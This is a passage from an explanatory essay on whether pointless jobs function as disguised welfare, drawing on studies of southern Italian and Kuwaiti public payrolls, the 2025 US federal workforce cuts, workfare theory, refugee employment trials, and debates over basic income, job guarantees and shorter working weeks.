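Rivalry also has benefits that may not show up in a company's profits. If the two drinks companies' teams cancel out because each advertises its lower prices, customers gain some of what the companies lose. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case partly cancel each other out, but people sign contracts with strangers because they know they could sue. Investors who hold the whole market rely on other investors to work out what each company is worth, and share prices would mean very little if nobody did this.

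This defence is strong for some of the work but weaker for the workers added last. Lockwood and colleagues cite research that share and bond prices have become no better at predicting companies' earnings since 1960, although the finance industry grew enormously. The last thousand analysts may be almost useless even if the first thousand are very useful. 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017), a careers charity's summary of these estimates, similarly suggests that finance might be good on average but harmful if it grows. An average loss of 33 cents per dollar is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding or removing one trader.

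### Who pays, and whether it is welfare

| Work | Who pays | Is it welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff | The firm's customers, owners or other staff | Not if the rule does some good; otherwise an unintended transfer |
| Health billing and insurance staff | Households, through premiums, taxes and lower wages | Partly, if fear of job losses helps to keep the system |
| Firemen on diesel trains | Railways, and customers who paid higher fares or freight charges | Largely yes |
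| Competing marketers and lawyers | Owners of both firms, or their customers | No |
| Traders and fund managers | Savers, through fees | No |

Employers pay marketers and traders, like lobbyists, to beat their rivals. Calling this pay welfare hides the more serious complaint that the work may harm others.

The firemen's jobs fit the word "welfare" best. The national agreement raised costs at nearly every railway, so no railway could undercut another by dropping its firemen, although trucks could undercut them all. The railways were paying partly for useful work and partly for peace with the unions, and after 1963 the remaining jobs existed fairly openly to look after the men who held them.

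One way to test whether a rule protects jobs is to see what happens when an employer finds another way to achieve the rule's original purpose. The arbitrators required an automatic safety device, the dead-man control, on yard engines that ran without a fireman. Most of the firemen still kept their jobs, because the rules now protected them as well as the trains. If software could file all of a compliance clerk's reports, most companies would let the clerk go unless the law required a human, as rules that require people to check AI systems do.

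## Government payrolls as hidden redistribution

A government can keep paying for unneeded work much longer than a company can, because no rival can undercut it and nobody can buy it and dismiss the staff. Taxes or, in some countries, oil revenue cover the cost. Politicians also want the votes of the people they hire, a motive that company managers don't have. The best evidence that salaries can work as disguised welfare therefore comes from public payrolls, especially in southern Italy and the Gulf.

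### Why give someone a job instead of money

Giving people cash is usually cheaper than creating posts for them. If a government only wanted to help the coordinator, it could send her the $35,000 she gained from her post and let her take the other job, saving $25,000. A politician who creates a post for her instead must be getting something else out of it.

Politicians may redistribute through government payrolls because this hides the transfer from voters. Economists of the "Chicago" school expect competition for votes to push politicians towards the cheapest way of helping a group, since a rival could offer the same help at less cost to everyone else. The "Virginia" school thinks voters know too little for this to work, so politicians prefer sneaky methods. *On the Form of Transfers to Special Interests* (Coate and Morris, 1995) presents a model in which politicians may choose the wasteful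 method, but only if voters are unsure both what a policy achieves and what kind of politician they have elected.

Suppose a mayor wants to enrich a builder. A cheque would reveal the favour, but an honest mayor might also commission a new road, so voters who don't know whether the town needs one can't tell whether it is a favour. If they knew the road was useless, it would expose the mayor as surely as the cheque. If they already knew the mayor was crooked, there would be no reputation to protect and the cheque would be cheaper. Office jobs seem even better cover than roads, because very few voters could say how many people a planning department needs, while anyone can see whether cars use a road.

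*Redistributive Public Employment* (Alesina, Baqir and Easterly, 2000) applied this idea to American cities, where politicians may hire people from a group that voters would refuse to support openly. It found significantly more city employees where incomes were more unequal and the population more ethnically divided. This fits the theory, since open redistribution probably meets the most resistance in such places. But these cities may also need more police officers, social workers and health staff, and the correlation can't rule that out.

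Disguising redistribution as a job is less useful to a politician who wants the recipient to know whom to thank. James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, in *The Political Economy of Clientelism* (2013), start from a bargain that neither side can enforce. A voter can take a politician's money and vote for somebody else, and a politician can promise money and fail to pay after the election. A public job helps with both problems. The politician can give it to one person and not to the neighbours, and can take it back. If it pays more than the holder could earn elsewhere, the holder also has a selfish reason to want the politician re-elected.

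In this theory, public employees are loyal to the politicians who gave them their jobs because of the job rent, meaning how much better the job is than their next-best option. A job at the going wage would create no loyalty, because the holder could lose it and be no worse off. Patronage should therefore work best where private jobs are scarce or badly paid, so politicians who rely on it have little reason to improve private employment.

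Colonnelli, Teso and Prem (2017), in *Patronage in the Allocation of Public Sector Jobs*, point out that politicians keep some say over hiring in virtually every country, even under strict civil service rules. In Brazil, they compared supporters of parties that narrowly won local elections with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. The winners' supporters were more likely to get public jobs, and this political hiring brought in less competent people. This is good evidence that politicians use jobs as rewards, though a party supporter hired in a school or a clinic may still do useful work.

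A job also spares the recipient from being labelled a welfare claimant, as Heller noted when he compared pointless jobs to workfare. The employee, like the politician, therefore has a reason not to look closely at the job's purpose.

### Half the wage bill in southern Italy

Italy has a rich North and a poor South, but it paid public employees almost the same everywhere. In the mid-1990s unemployment was 6.7 per cent in the North and 21 per cent in the South, and private employers in the South paid similar workers about 19 per cent less. A public job therefore paid about 26 per cent more than a private one in the South, and 12.5 per cent more in the North. Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno (2001), in *Redistribution Through Public Employment*, concluded that about half of what the state spent on public wages in the South was a subsidy from the North.

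They reached this figure by estimating how many southern posts were surplus and how much the remaining workers were overpaid. They used northern staffing as the standard for the number of posts, so the result depends heavily on what counts as the same level of staffing. The last column below combines each estimate with overpayment of 14.5 per cent, the middle of their range.

| If the South had as many public employees as the North for each... | Surplus posts in the South | Subsidy as a share of the wage bill |
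|---|---|---|
| Resident | 19.6% | 31% |
| Member of the labour force | 32.2% | 42% |
| Unit of consumption | 37.6% | 47% |
| Person in work | 43.5% | 52% |
| Unit of economic output | 54.9% | 61% |

Because no single standard is obviously right, Alesina and colleagues also estimated how public employment in 43 northern provinces varied with income, age, urbanisation and the size of the service sector. They then used this pattern to predict how many public employees the South would have. By this method, 38 to 43 per cent of southern posts were surplus. The estimate looks more precise than it is, since those characteristics explained less than a fifth of the variation in public employment among the northern provinces.

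They estimated the excess pay in two ways. Price indices for six northern and seven southern cities had diverged by 14.3 per cent between 1947 and 1995, so equal pay bought more in the South. They also calculated that public pay in the South would have had to fall by about 16 to 18 per cent to match the North's ratio of public to private pay. They settled on a range of 11 to 18 per cent.

If *Q* is the share of surplus posts and *P* is the share of pay that is excessive, the subsidy as a share of the wage bill is *Q* + *P*(1 − *Q*). The second term counts excess pay only in the posts that are not surplus, because the first term already includes the whole salary of the others. For example, if 100 public employees each earn 100 dollars a day, the wage bill is 10,000 dollars. If 41 of the posts are surplus, they cost 4,100 dollars. If the other 59 employees each earn 14.50 dollars too much,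 that adds about 856 dollars. The subsidy is then about 4,956 dollars, or almost half the wage bill. Less typical values of *Q* and *P* give estimates from 30 to 65 per cent.

The larger staff did not seem to produce better services. In 1996 about 25,000 tax staff in the North collected 213 trillion lire, while nearly as many in the South collected 34 trillion. The North's economy was only about 2.3 times the size of the South's, so the difference in income explains only part of this sixfold gap. A northern postal worker handled about ten times as many letters and parcels as a southern one. In a 1993 survey, northern householders rated their municipal offices 6.3 out of ten on average, and southern householders rated theirs 4.6. The political scientist Robert Putnam had sent regional governments three requests for information. The best northern regions answered two of them thoroughly within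 a week, whereas Calabria, Campania and Sardinia answered none until somebody telephoned or visited.

### What the surplus employees did

Many of the extra public employees were teachers. The South had 6.1 public employees for every 100 residents and the North had 5.1, and education and research accounted for about three-quarters of the gap. The South also had more children and slightly larger classes, so most of these teachers had classes to teach. Alesina and colleagues still count this as redistribution, since a poorer region could normally afford fewer teachers.

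Office work is a better candidate for make-work. Central and regional administration employed 2.17 people per 100 residents in the South, nearly a quarter more than the 1.76 in the North. This surplus is substantial, but much smaller than one would expect from the figure of "half the wage bill". That figure depends partly on the view that a poor region should have fewer public employees per person than a rich one. If every citizen is entitled to the same services, the relevant estimate is in the first row of the table, where the subsidy is 31 per cent and roughly 12 points of it are excess pay.

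Italy's public payroll fits the idea of disguised redistribution better than that of bought loyalty. Northern voters might have rejected an open tax to support the South, but they could not easily tell how many teachers southern schools needed. In an earlier version of the study, Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno (1999) made the same point about forest rangers and added that handing out public jobs was a well-known way to buy votes in the South. But Italian public jobs were virtually for life, so politicians could not threaten to take them back. They would have to buy votes with the hiring itself, or with the hope that a son or daughter might be hired next.

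Public employment ran in families. In the South, 49 per cent of household heads with a parent in the public sector also worked in it, compared with 24 per cent of other household heads. The ratio was also about two to one in the North, at 36 and 18 per cent, so the pattern does not depend on southern patronage.

### Job search and private business

The study also describes a harm that the coordinator example leaves out. If a region's best jobs are in the public sector, people may train for those jobs, wait for them and stop looking for others. Private employers then have to match public-sector pay and security to attract workers. The 1999 version calls the result a "culture of dependency", in which fewer private jobs lead to more demand for public ones.

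The evidence for this is mixed. Across Italy, the odds that a public employee had recently looked for another job were about 75 per cent lower than for a private employee with similar schooling and experience. The gap was wider in the South, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant. We would expect anybody with a secure, well-paid job to look less for another, whether or not the job is useful. More public employment went with fewer people running their own business, but only after Alesina and colleagues accounted for people in poor regions often becoming self-employed because they can't find other work.

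Later cuts to Italy's public workforce provided a better test. From the 1990s a series of laws shrank it, mostly by stopping public bodies from replacing people who left. Auricchio, Ciani and colleagues (2020), in *Life after public employment retrenchment*, compared municipalities between the censuses of 2001 and 2011. A simple comparison would have been misleading, because a town might lose public and private jobs together when its economy fails, so they predicted each town's public job losses from the kinds of public employee it had in 2001 and the national change in each kind. A town with many staff in a shrinking branch of government would lose posts regardless of its own economy.

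The towns that lost more public jobs gained private ones, mostly in manufacturing. According to a summary of the work on the economics website VoxEU, each public job had displaced nearly 0.7 private jobs. A town that lost 100 public jobs would therefore gain almost 70 private ones, for a net loss of about 30. The suggested reason is that well-paid public employees push up local house prices, which leads some private-sector workers to move away.

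This result weakens the case for make-work as support. In the coordinator example, society loses little if she has no other job to go to. The Italian figures suggest that another job would have existed for about two in three posts, though not necessarily for the same person. These figures may not apply elsewhere. In a study of Spanish cities, public jobs increased private employment, and in Bonn they had almost no effect on it after the West German government moved there. Some of the Italian gains may also have come from neighbouring towns, which would make the national gain smaller than the local one.

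### Kuwait

The clearest white-collar case is in the Gulf states, where governments distribute oil income to citizens partly by employing them. The IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) describes the system in detail. About 80 per cent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, while foreigners fill the vast majority of private-sector jobs. The public wage bill was over 31 per cent of GDP in the 2024–25 financial year, or about 50 billion dollars. Some of this pays teachers, nurses and police officers, but much of it pays ministry staff.

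Government jobs in Kuwait offer shorter hours, more security and 40 to 60 per cent more pay than comparable private jobs. Between 29 and 38 per cent of a public salary is therefore job rent, or pay above the private rate, not counting the shorter hours. The pay system has about 20 scales and 60 kinds of allowance. Allowances can make up to 70 per cent of a salary, and individual ministries set them with little oversight. Promotion depends more on length of service than on performance.

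The Kuwaiti government does not need to hide this redistribution from taxpayers. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, so Kuwait has no equivalent of the Milanese voter who might object to supporting Naples. The state also openly gives its citizens large benefits, including energy subsidies worth about 7 per cent of GDP and a housing scheme that costs about 4 per cent. Coate and Morris's explanation for disguised transfers therefore fits Kuwait badly. The government may instead favour salaries because they can vary with rank, ministry and length of service, unlike an equal payment to every citizen, and because a job gives the recipient an occupation as well as an income.

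There is stronger evidence that government salaries distribute oil income than that the work is useless. The IMF notes that Kuwait trails its neighbours and other comparable countries in education and government effectiveness despite its large wage bill. That could mean the government has too many staff, or that it has the right number but organises them badly. The IMF is more definite that private firms must offer higher wages to attract Kuwaitis and that the wage bill has crowded out public investment. If the state keeps hiring at its current pace, the bill could reach 45 per cent of GDP by 2050.

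In January 2026 Kuwait's Civil Service Council approved changes that tie allowances and other benefits to performance. The IMF wants the government to go further by hiring no more people than retire, and by letting pay rise more slowly than prices until the public-sector pay premium shrinks. It also suggests temporary wage subsidies for Kuwaitis who take private-sector jobs, which would make part of the transfer visible and give it an end date.

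In 2024, for the first time in a decade, Kuwaitis filled more new jobs in private firms than in government. Arab Times' *Kuwait private-sector salaries for Kuwaiti citizens jump 29.1%* (2026) reports that their average private-sector pay was 1,433 dinars by June 2026. If public pay rose more slowly, the public-sector pay premium has narrowed, though the private average can also rise when better-paid people join.

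Kuwait's government has less money to spend on the old system. It reported a deficit of 23.09 billion dollars for 2025–26, with revenue 9.7 per cent below forecast, according to Zawya's *Kuwait reports deficit of $23.09bln in FY 2025-2026, finance ministry says*. In September 2026 a decree let the treasury draw, within strict limits, on the Future Generations Fund, its long-term oil savings, according to MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026).

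Kuwait's first large job cuts may have affected few citizens. The education ministry moved to dismiss 7,019 teachers and save 42 million dinars, according to Arab Times' *7,019 Teachers Face Termination as Kuwait Moves to Cut KD 42 Million* (2026). If that is a yearly saving, it comes to about 500 dinars a month per teacher, roughly a third of what Kuwaitis earn in private firms, so most of the teachers were probably foreigners. A government that used its payroll to share oil income among citizens would dismiss foreigners first, even if they did more of the work.

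### The case for public employees

The natural objection is that Dur and van Lent found public employees much less likely than business staff to call their jobs useless. If governments hired people mainly to support them, we might expect many of those people to notice.

The objection is strong for teachers, nurses and firefighters, who make up much of the public workforce. It is weaker for government clerks, whose answers were close to the overall average. It also does not cover overstaffing, because surplus staff can still spend the day on real work.

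The objection also shows that a "subsidy" may or may not be a waste. If taxpayers in Milan pay most of a Naples teacher's salary, it is close to a transfer for them, because most of the benefit goes to the children in the class. But society may lose nothing overall, because the lessons can easily be worth more than the salary. If the same taxpayers paid the same salary to a clerk who files forms that nobody reads, it would be both a transfer and a waste. The Italian estimate adds both kinds of subsidy together.

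### The American cuts of 2025

Removing public employees and observing the effects should help show which jobs are useful and which are make-work. The United States did something like this in 2025, though not as a careful experiment. Elon Musk, who had already cut most of Twitter's staff, was the public face of the effort through the new Department of Government Efficiency. On 28 January the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, emailed federal employees that if they resigned, they would keep their pay and benefits until the end of September, in most cases without having to work.

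About 75,000 people accepted the first offer, and by the end of July about 154,000 had accepted it or a later one. Scott Kupor, who ran the agency, said in November that about 317,000 people had left the federal workforce that year and 68,000 had joined. That shrank the workforce by roughly a tenth, from about 2.4 million at the start of the year.

The government therefore paid many of these people to do nothing for up to eight months. Democratic staff on a Senate investigations subcommittee put the cost at $14.8 billion, assuming about 200,000 people took part. This was an open transfer. The pay was a gift to employees who were about to retire anyway, but for those who would have stayed another ten years, it spared the government a decade of salaries. Someone earning $90,000 a year would cost the government $60,000 over those eight months. The government would recover that within another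 eight months, as long as the work was worth nothing and nobody had to be hired to do it.

Agencies soon found that some of the work was needed. In February the Energy Department dismissed several hundred people at the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. The Agriculture Department tried to bring back staff who had worked on bird flu. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, invited hundreds of employees to return in October after about seven months on paid leave. The National Weather Service lost more than 500 people, then got permission to hire up to 450.

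These reversals show that the cuts removed useful posts, but they are weak evidence of how many useless ones there were. The government had not looked for surplus jobs. It dismissed many probationary employees, who were mostly in their first year or two in a post, because they had the least legal protection. In March judges ordered agencies to reinstate nearly 25,000 of them, and many went straight onto paid leave. The resignation offer appealed most to people who were close to retirement or could easily find other work, whatever they did for the government.

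Tax collection is the easiest government work to check for hidden welfare, because its output is money. The Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, and its inspector general reported that 31 per cent of its revenue agents, who carry out the more complex audits, had left by March. An agent who recovers more in unpaid tax than the job costs is not receiving welfare, and dismissing that agent increases the deficit. The southern Italian tax offices show that tax collection can also be badly overstaffed, so whether an inspector's salary is a subsidy depends on how many inspectors the office already has.

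## Whether a pointless job is a good form of welfare

Anyone who wants to support a person can give them money or pay them to do something useless. Both provide an income, so the useless job is better only if it has some advantage over money alone. It might reach the people who need help, cost less, make recipients happier or maintain their skills.

Cash usually costs less than a pointless job, as in the coordinator's case, but only slightly less if the worker has no other job to go to. The argument for pointless work therefore depends mostly on who gets the help and what the work does for them.

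### Useless work as a test of need

Useless work can save money if it puts off people who don't need help. Besley and Coate (1992) work out when this happens in *Workfare versus Welfare*, which models a government that wants to bring everybody up to a minimum income as cheaply as possible but can't tell who is poor. If it offers cash, everybody will claim it. If it asks for some hours of work in return, better-off people lose more by claiming, because they could earn more in those hours elsewhere. They assume that the work produces nothing, so its only purpose is to separate the poor from everybody else.

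Suppose the government wants each of 100 people to have at least $300 a week. Thirty of them earn $10 an hour for 24 hours, which leaves them $60 short. The other 70 earn $20 an hour for 40 hours. If the government can't tell the two groups apart, it has to send $60 to all 100, at a cost of $6,000. Instead it could offer $120 for six hours of useless work. A poor person who accepts gives up six hours of ordinary work, earns $180 from the rest and ends up with $300. A better-off person would give up $120 in wages to get $120, and so would have no reason to apply. The government pays 30 people $120 each, or $3,600 in total.

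Half of each payment only replaces wages that the poor person gave up, so requiring useless work saves money only if the poor are few or earn much less than other people. Useless work is certain to cost less than cash when *L* < (1 − *p*)*H*, where *L* is the lower wage, *H* is the higher wage and *p* is the share of people who are poor. The condition holds here because 10 < 14. If more than half of the 100 people were poor, cash would cost less.

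The argument is weaker in countries with good tax records. Someone earning $800 a week would have to cut their earnings to $240 to pass as poor, and few people would do that for $60. Besley and Coate therefore think it applies best to developing countries, and they note that British officials in colonial India used public works this way during famines. They also admit that a work test can turn away the wrong people, such as those too ill to work who can't easily prove it.

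Office jobs fit the argument badly because it only works if the job is poor enough to put off people with better options. A pointless job that pays $90,000 attracts nearly everyone who earns less than that. According to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a research review by a team at Google DeepMind, generous government jobs in the Gulf states are so attractive that many young citizens stay unemployed until one comes up.

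Besley and Coate discuss another reason to demand useless work, which is to make people try harder to avoid poverty. The English Poor Law of 1834 put poor people in workhouses for this reason, so that relief would be less attractive than the worst ordinary job, but a comfortable desk job is too pleasant to deter anyone in this way.

### Support for people who are already comfortable

Employers choose who gets a pointless office job, usually on the basis of degrees, experience or, as with Rufus, family connections. Pay also tends to follow qualifications and previous salary. Suppose two-thirds of the pay for a pointless job is a transfer from the company. A clerk paid $30,000 then receives a transfer of $20,000 and a director paid $180,000 receives one of $120,000, although the director almost certainly needs it less. Someone who is too ill to work, or who looks after a parent at home, receives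 nothing and may pay part of the cost through higher prices.

This follows from how companies hire and pay people. Nobody has measured how the transfers are distributed, because surveys of useless work don't collect data on what a job is worth to the employer.

A defender could reply that the support is insurance against a sudden fall in income, not poor relief. Many countries pay higher unemployment benefits to people who earned more, and few voters find this outrageous. But unemployment insurance pays people after they lose their jobs, whereas hidden support through salaries stops at that point, when they need it most.

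### Work or cash in a refugee camp

The best evidence that work can do more for people than money comes from the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. Most of the refugees had fled mass violence in Myanmar in 2017, and Bangladesh did not allow them to take ordinary jobs. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 adults in 149 blocks of the camps and randomly divided the blocks into three groups for eight weeks:

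- In 33 blocks, people received 50 taka a week (about 60 US cents) for answering a short survey.
- In another 33 blocks, people received 450 taka a week for the same survey.
- In 83 blocks, people received 150 taka a day for an average of three days' work a week, which also came to 450 taka.

The workers walked around their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. Hussam and colleagues told them that aid organisations could provide better services if they knew how refugees spent their time.

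At the end, an index of well-being based on seven measures, including depression, stress and self-worth, was 0.21 units higher among the workers than in the first group. It was 0.06 higher among those who received the same amount as cash, a difference that could easily be chance. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, slightly less than the gap of 0.26 at the start between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence and those who had not. When Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week, about 70 per cent were willing to do it for nothing. About 55 per cent preferred the unpaid week to answering a brief survey for 200 taka, a sum as large as their average savings.

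The workers had no reason to think this job was pointless. But Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the benefit came from serving the community or meeting more people. The clearest link was with how valuable the workers felt to their families. Among men, work raised this feeling and cash alone seemed to lower it, while women gained from both. A pointless office job might therefore help too, as long as the family respects it. But Hussam and colleagues did not compare useful tasks with useless ones, so they can't say what would have happened if everybody had known that the sheets would be thrown away.

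Workers' reported wellbeing fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since they had last worked, which suggests that an idle post like Gerte's would do less for wellbeing than one with real work to do. The refugees had few other ways to fill their time, so an office worker who could retrain, volunteer or look for another job might gain less from work and more from cash.

### Sheets in the shredder

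Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, tested what happens when people can see that their work is pointless. They paid 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find pairs of the letter *s* on sheets of random letters. The first sheet earned 55 cents and each further sheet 5 cents less, until the student chose to stop. In a second experiment, 40 male Harvard students built identical Lego figures of 40 pieces each. The first earned $2.00 and each further one 11 cents less. Ariely and colleagues varied only what happened to the finished work:

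| Task | What the experimenter did with the work | Average completed | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter sheets | Looked it over and filed it under the student's name | 9.0 | $3.01 |
| Letter sheets | Put it on a pile without looking | 6.8 | $2.60 |
| Letter sheets | Shredded it without looking | 6.3 | $2.42 |
| Lego figures | Left it on the desk | 10.6 | $14.40 |
| Lego figures | Took it apart while the student built the next one | 7.2 | $11.52 |

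The typical student whose Lego figures were taken apart stopped when the pay fell to $1.40, compared with $1.01 for the others. So students wanted about 40 per cent more money to do the same work when they could see it undone. If the same were true of salaries, which is a big leap from a few dollars for building Lego, the coordinator would need $77,000 in her pointless job to be as well off as on $55,000 in a useful one. Her real gain would then be $13,000, or 22 cents for each dollar her employer gives away, instead of 58 cents.

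The letter-sheet experiment gives the other side some support. The task was equally useless in every group, yet students did much more of it when somebody glanced at each sheet and put it in a folder. Ignoring the sheets was almost as discouraging as shredding them. A manager who reads unneeded reports may therefore make writing them quite bearable, unlike Betsy's work on forms that everyone forgot.

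But a pointless job only works as welfare if the pretence that it is useful holds. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people can see an order to do plainly useless work as a show of power, like making prisoners dig holes and fill them in. People who depend on the salary from a pointless job also can't leave as easily as the students in their experiments, who could go after an hour or so. In surveys, people who feel useless at work report much lower wellbeing.

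### Which benefits need the work to matter

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides money, a job provides daily structure, contact with other people, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Chan and colleagues cite an Australian study of unemployed people in which money worries were the strongest predictor of low wellbeing. Status, structure and shared purpose also made a difference, but social contact and activity did not.

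Cash can deal with money worries. Even a useless job presumably gives the day some structure if it has regular hours, but unpaid activities can do that too. Older people who volunteer for only an hour or two a week tend to be more satisfied and healthier than those who don't, though healthier people may also be more likely to volunteer. The benefits are larger when volunteers feel appreciated, which fits what happened with the letter sheets.

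The strongest advantage of a pointless job over cash is status, which depends on what other people think. Chan and colleagues describe a German study in which unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They were still not working, but nobody expected them to any longer. A pointless job can remove the same shame long before retirement, if everybody takes it for a real job. An open benefit payment can't do this, at least while most people think adults ought to work.

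Of all the benefits of work, a pointless job is least able to provide a sense of purpose. Chan and colleagues report that retirement slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, but often increases it for people leaving physically demanding jobs with little freedom. Having a job therefore does not guarantee a sense of purpose.

Losing a job can do serious harm. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79 per cent more likely to die that year than similar workers who had not, and still 11 per cent more likely 20 years later. If the only alternative is to dismiss people with a benefit and no prospects, keeping them in a pointless post may be kinder. But people who choose to retire do much better than those forced to, so offering workers money to leave voluntarily might avoid much of the harm.

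Chan and colleagues conclude that basic income on its own would fall well short, because it replaces only the money. That may be right, but their review left out basic-income trials. Their evidence comes mainly from people who lost a job, retired or won a lottery, most of whom did not have a guaranteed income that they could add to by working.

### Skills

Some work is probably better for the mind than none. Chan and colleagues report good evidence that early retirement speeds up mental decline. In the refugee camps, people with jobs did better on tests of memory and arithmetic than people given cash, although the job required no reading or arithmetic. Hussam and colleagues think this was because the workers were less depressed.

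A job can keep people alert without keeping them employable. In the Lego experiment, fast builders made far more figures than slow ones when the figures stayed on the desk (a correlation of 0.84 between speed and output). When the experimenter took the figures apart, speed made little difference (0.25). The more able students apparently stopped bothering to use their ability.

A pointless job could also make somebody harder to employ elsewhere. Suppose that after ten years of writing reports nobody needs, the coordinator's next-best job would pay $45,000 instead of $55,000. Her job rent has risen from $35,000 to $45,000, so the post looks more generous, but only because it has reduced what she could earn elsewhere. Something similar may have happened in the Gulf, where governments struggled to move citizens into private work after oil prices fell in 2014, partly because people were used to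 high public pay.

Useful public work has a better record. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Depression, raised its members' lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent and lengthened their lives by about a year, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. Cash can pay for training, but people who use it to stop working may also lose skills.

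### Graeber's answer: pay everyone

In the last chapter of *Bullshit Jobs*, Graeber argues for a universal basic income large enough to live on. People could then leave pointless jobs, and the state could close much of the bureaucracy that decides who deserves help. He accepts that some people would spend their time on things others find silly, such as writing bad poetry. But if more than a third of workers already think their jobs are pointless, he does not see how people choosing for themselves would do any worse. This argument relies on the YouGov figure, which is probably far too high for his purpose.

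A basic income reaches the people that pointless jobs miss, but it is expensive. Paying $12,000 a year to roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, before counting savings on other benefits or extra tax from better-off recipients. A 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, also argues that some recipients would never work, so everyone else would lose what they might have produced. It gives the example of 1900, when about 40 per cent of American workers were on farms. If the government had introduced a basic income to replace the farm jobs that were about to disappear, the essay argues, millions of people would not have moved into factories, and the country would have had fewer cars and washing machines.

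This objection is even stronger against pointless jobs. Someone with a basic income can take a factory job and keep the payment, but someone in a dummy job has to give up the salary to take one, and is busy all day in the meantime. The essay also accepts that a basic income would be easier to afford if AI did destroy a large share of jobs, because output would rise enormously.

### Guaranteed jobs

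A job guarantee is a public promise of paid work to anyone who wants it. Supporters want the state to openly provide the structure and social standing of a job, and to choose work that somebody needs. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates a trial of the idea in Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town that includes Marienthal. Jahoda and her colleagues had studied mass unemployment in Marienthal after a factory closed there in the 1930s.

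From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least a year, or for nine months and at risk of reaching a year. After about eight weeks of training, most participants worked for a social enterprise on projects for the town, and others took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Kasy and Lehner randomly chose which of the first 62 participants would start four months before the rest, then compared the two groups while the second was still waiting.

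The participants who had started were better off financially and had more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose and recognition, but their physical health hardly changed. Long-term unemployment almost disappeared from the town, and there was no sign that other residents lost work. The employment service's spending temporarily rose by 28 per cent, and participants' incomes rose by the full amount of the extra spending.

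This scheme was much better targeted than a pointless office job, because only the long-term unemployed could apply. But Kasy and Lehner compared the jobs with ordinary unemployment support, not with an equal sum of cash, so some of the gain must have come from the money. It is also easier to find useful work for 62 people than for millions. If a national scheme ran out of worthwhile projects, it would create the same pointless jobs it was meant to replace, though their purpose would at least be public.

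Supporters also expect a job guarantee to help people who never use it. INET Oxford, an economics research institute, argues that workers could turn down unfair jobs if they had a decent one to fall back on. A basic income would have the same effect, whereas a pointless office job gives its holder a reason to put up with bad treatment.

### A three-day week

People could also share out the useful work and each work fewer hours. The economist Alex Tabarrok points out that 60 per cent of people working full time would work the same total hours as everybody working a three-day week, though the first sounds like a disaster and the second like a triumph. He told Fortune that Americans' annual working hours have fallen by about 40 per cent since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top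 economist says*). He wants governments to declare more public holidays as an AI dividend.

The hours may be the same, but the incomes differ. Somebody who moves from a five-day week to a three-day week at the same hourly rate loses 40 per cent of their pay, and the rate would have to rise by two-thirds to make up for it. Hours are also hard to share between occupations. If AI replaces accountants but not nurses, a nurse can't hand over two days to an accountant.

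Shorter hours work best where a company is already overstaffed. If ten clerks do the work of eight, each could work four days instead of five for the same salary, and the company would get the same work done at the same cost. The evidence on wellbeing also favours short hours over no work. The refugees benefited from working only about seven and a half hours a week, and in several studies 85 to 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working, though some cut their hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time.

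When tasks take less time, employers tend to keep the time saved. Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Fortune that AI had cut some eight-hour tasks to two hours, and that he could now get 20 hours of work done. This may be a good use of the time if customers want the extra output, but otherwise it could fill the day with new work that nobody needs.

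### What people say they want

Most polls find more support for guaranteed jobs than for a guaranteed income. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, who imagined a future in which AI does most tasks. Fifty-two per cent preferred a society with guaranteed jobs, and 39 per cent preferred one with a guaranteed income. The gap was smaller in North America, at 47 to 41 per cent. Perrigo's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) quotes Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher, who thinks people trust work to get them ahead more than they trust the AI economy to pay them.

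The survey tested guaranteed jobs with shorter hours and better conditions, not pointless jobs or even ordinary ones, so some people may have been choosing Tabarrok's solution. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and two-thirds were under 35.

American polling also shows support for guaranteed jobs. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (March 2026) reported that 65 per cent of 1,000 adults favoured a federal job guarantee funded by a higher tax on incomes above $200,000, while 23 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 75 per cent when the tax applied only above $1 million, which suggests that the tax was part of the appeal.

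Unemployed people would be the most affected by guaranteed jobs or a guaranteed income, and they don't seem to regard the two policies as rivals. *What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026) analyses a survey of unemployed Austrians, carried out no later than 2022, in which each person heard about schemes paying €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000 a month, chosen at random. Majorities supported both policies, with more support for jobs, and hardly anyone supported the income but opposed the jobs. However, the survey described the income as replacing existing benefits and the jobs as an addition to them, which probably favoured the jobs. Willingness to take a guaranteed job rose most between €1,000, which was about the average unemployment benefit, and €1,500, so pay mattered as well as work.

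In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, people who preferred guaranteed jobs mostly talked about purpose, identity and contact with others. A pointless job would presumably not satisfy someone who wants work to give them purpose.

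## Whether AI is removing these jobs

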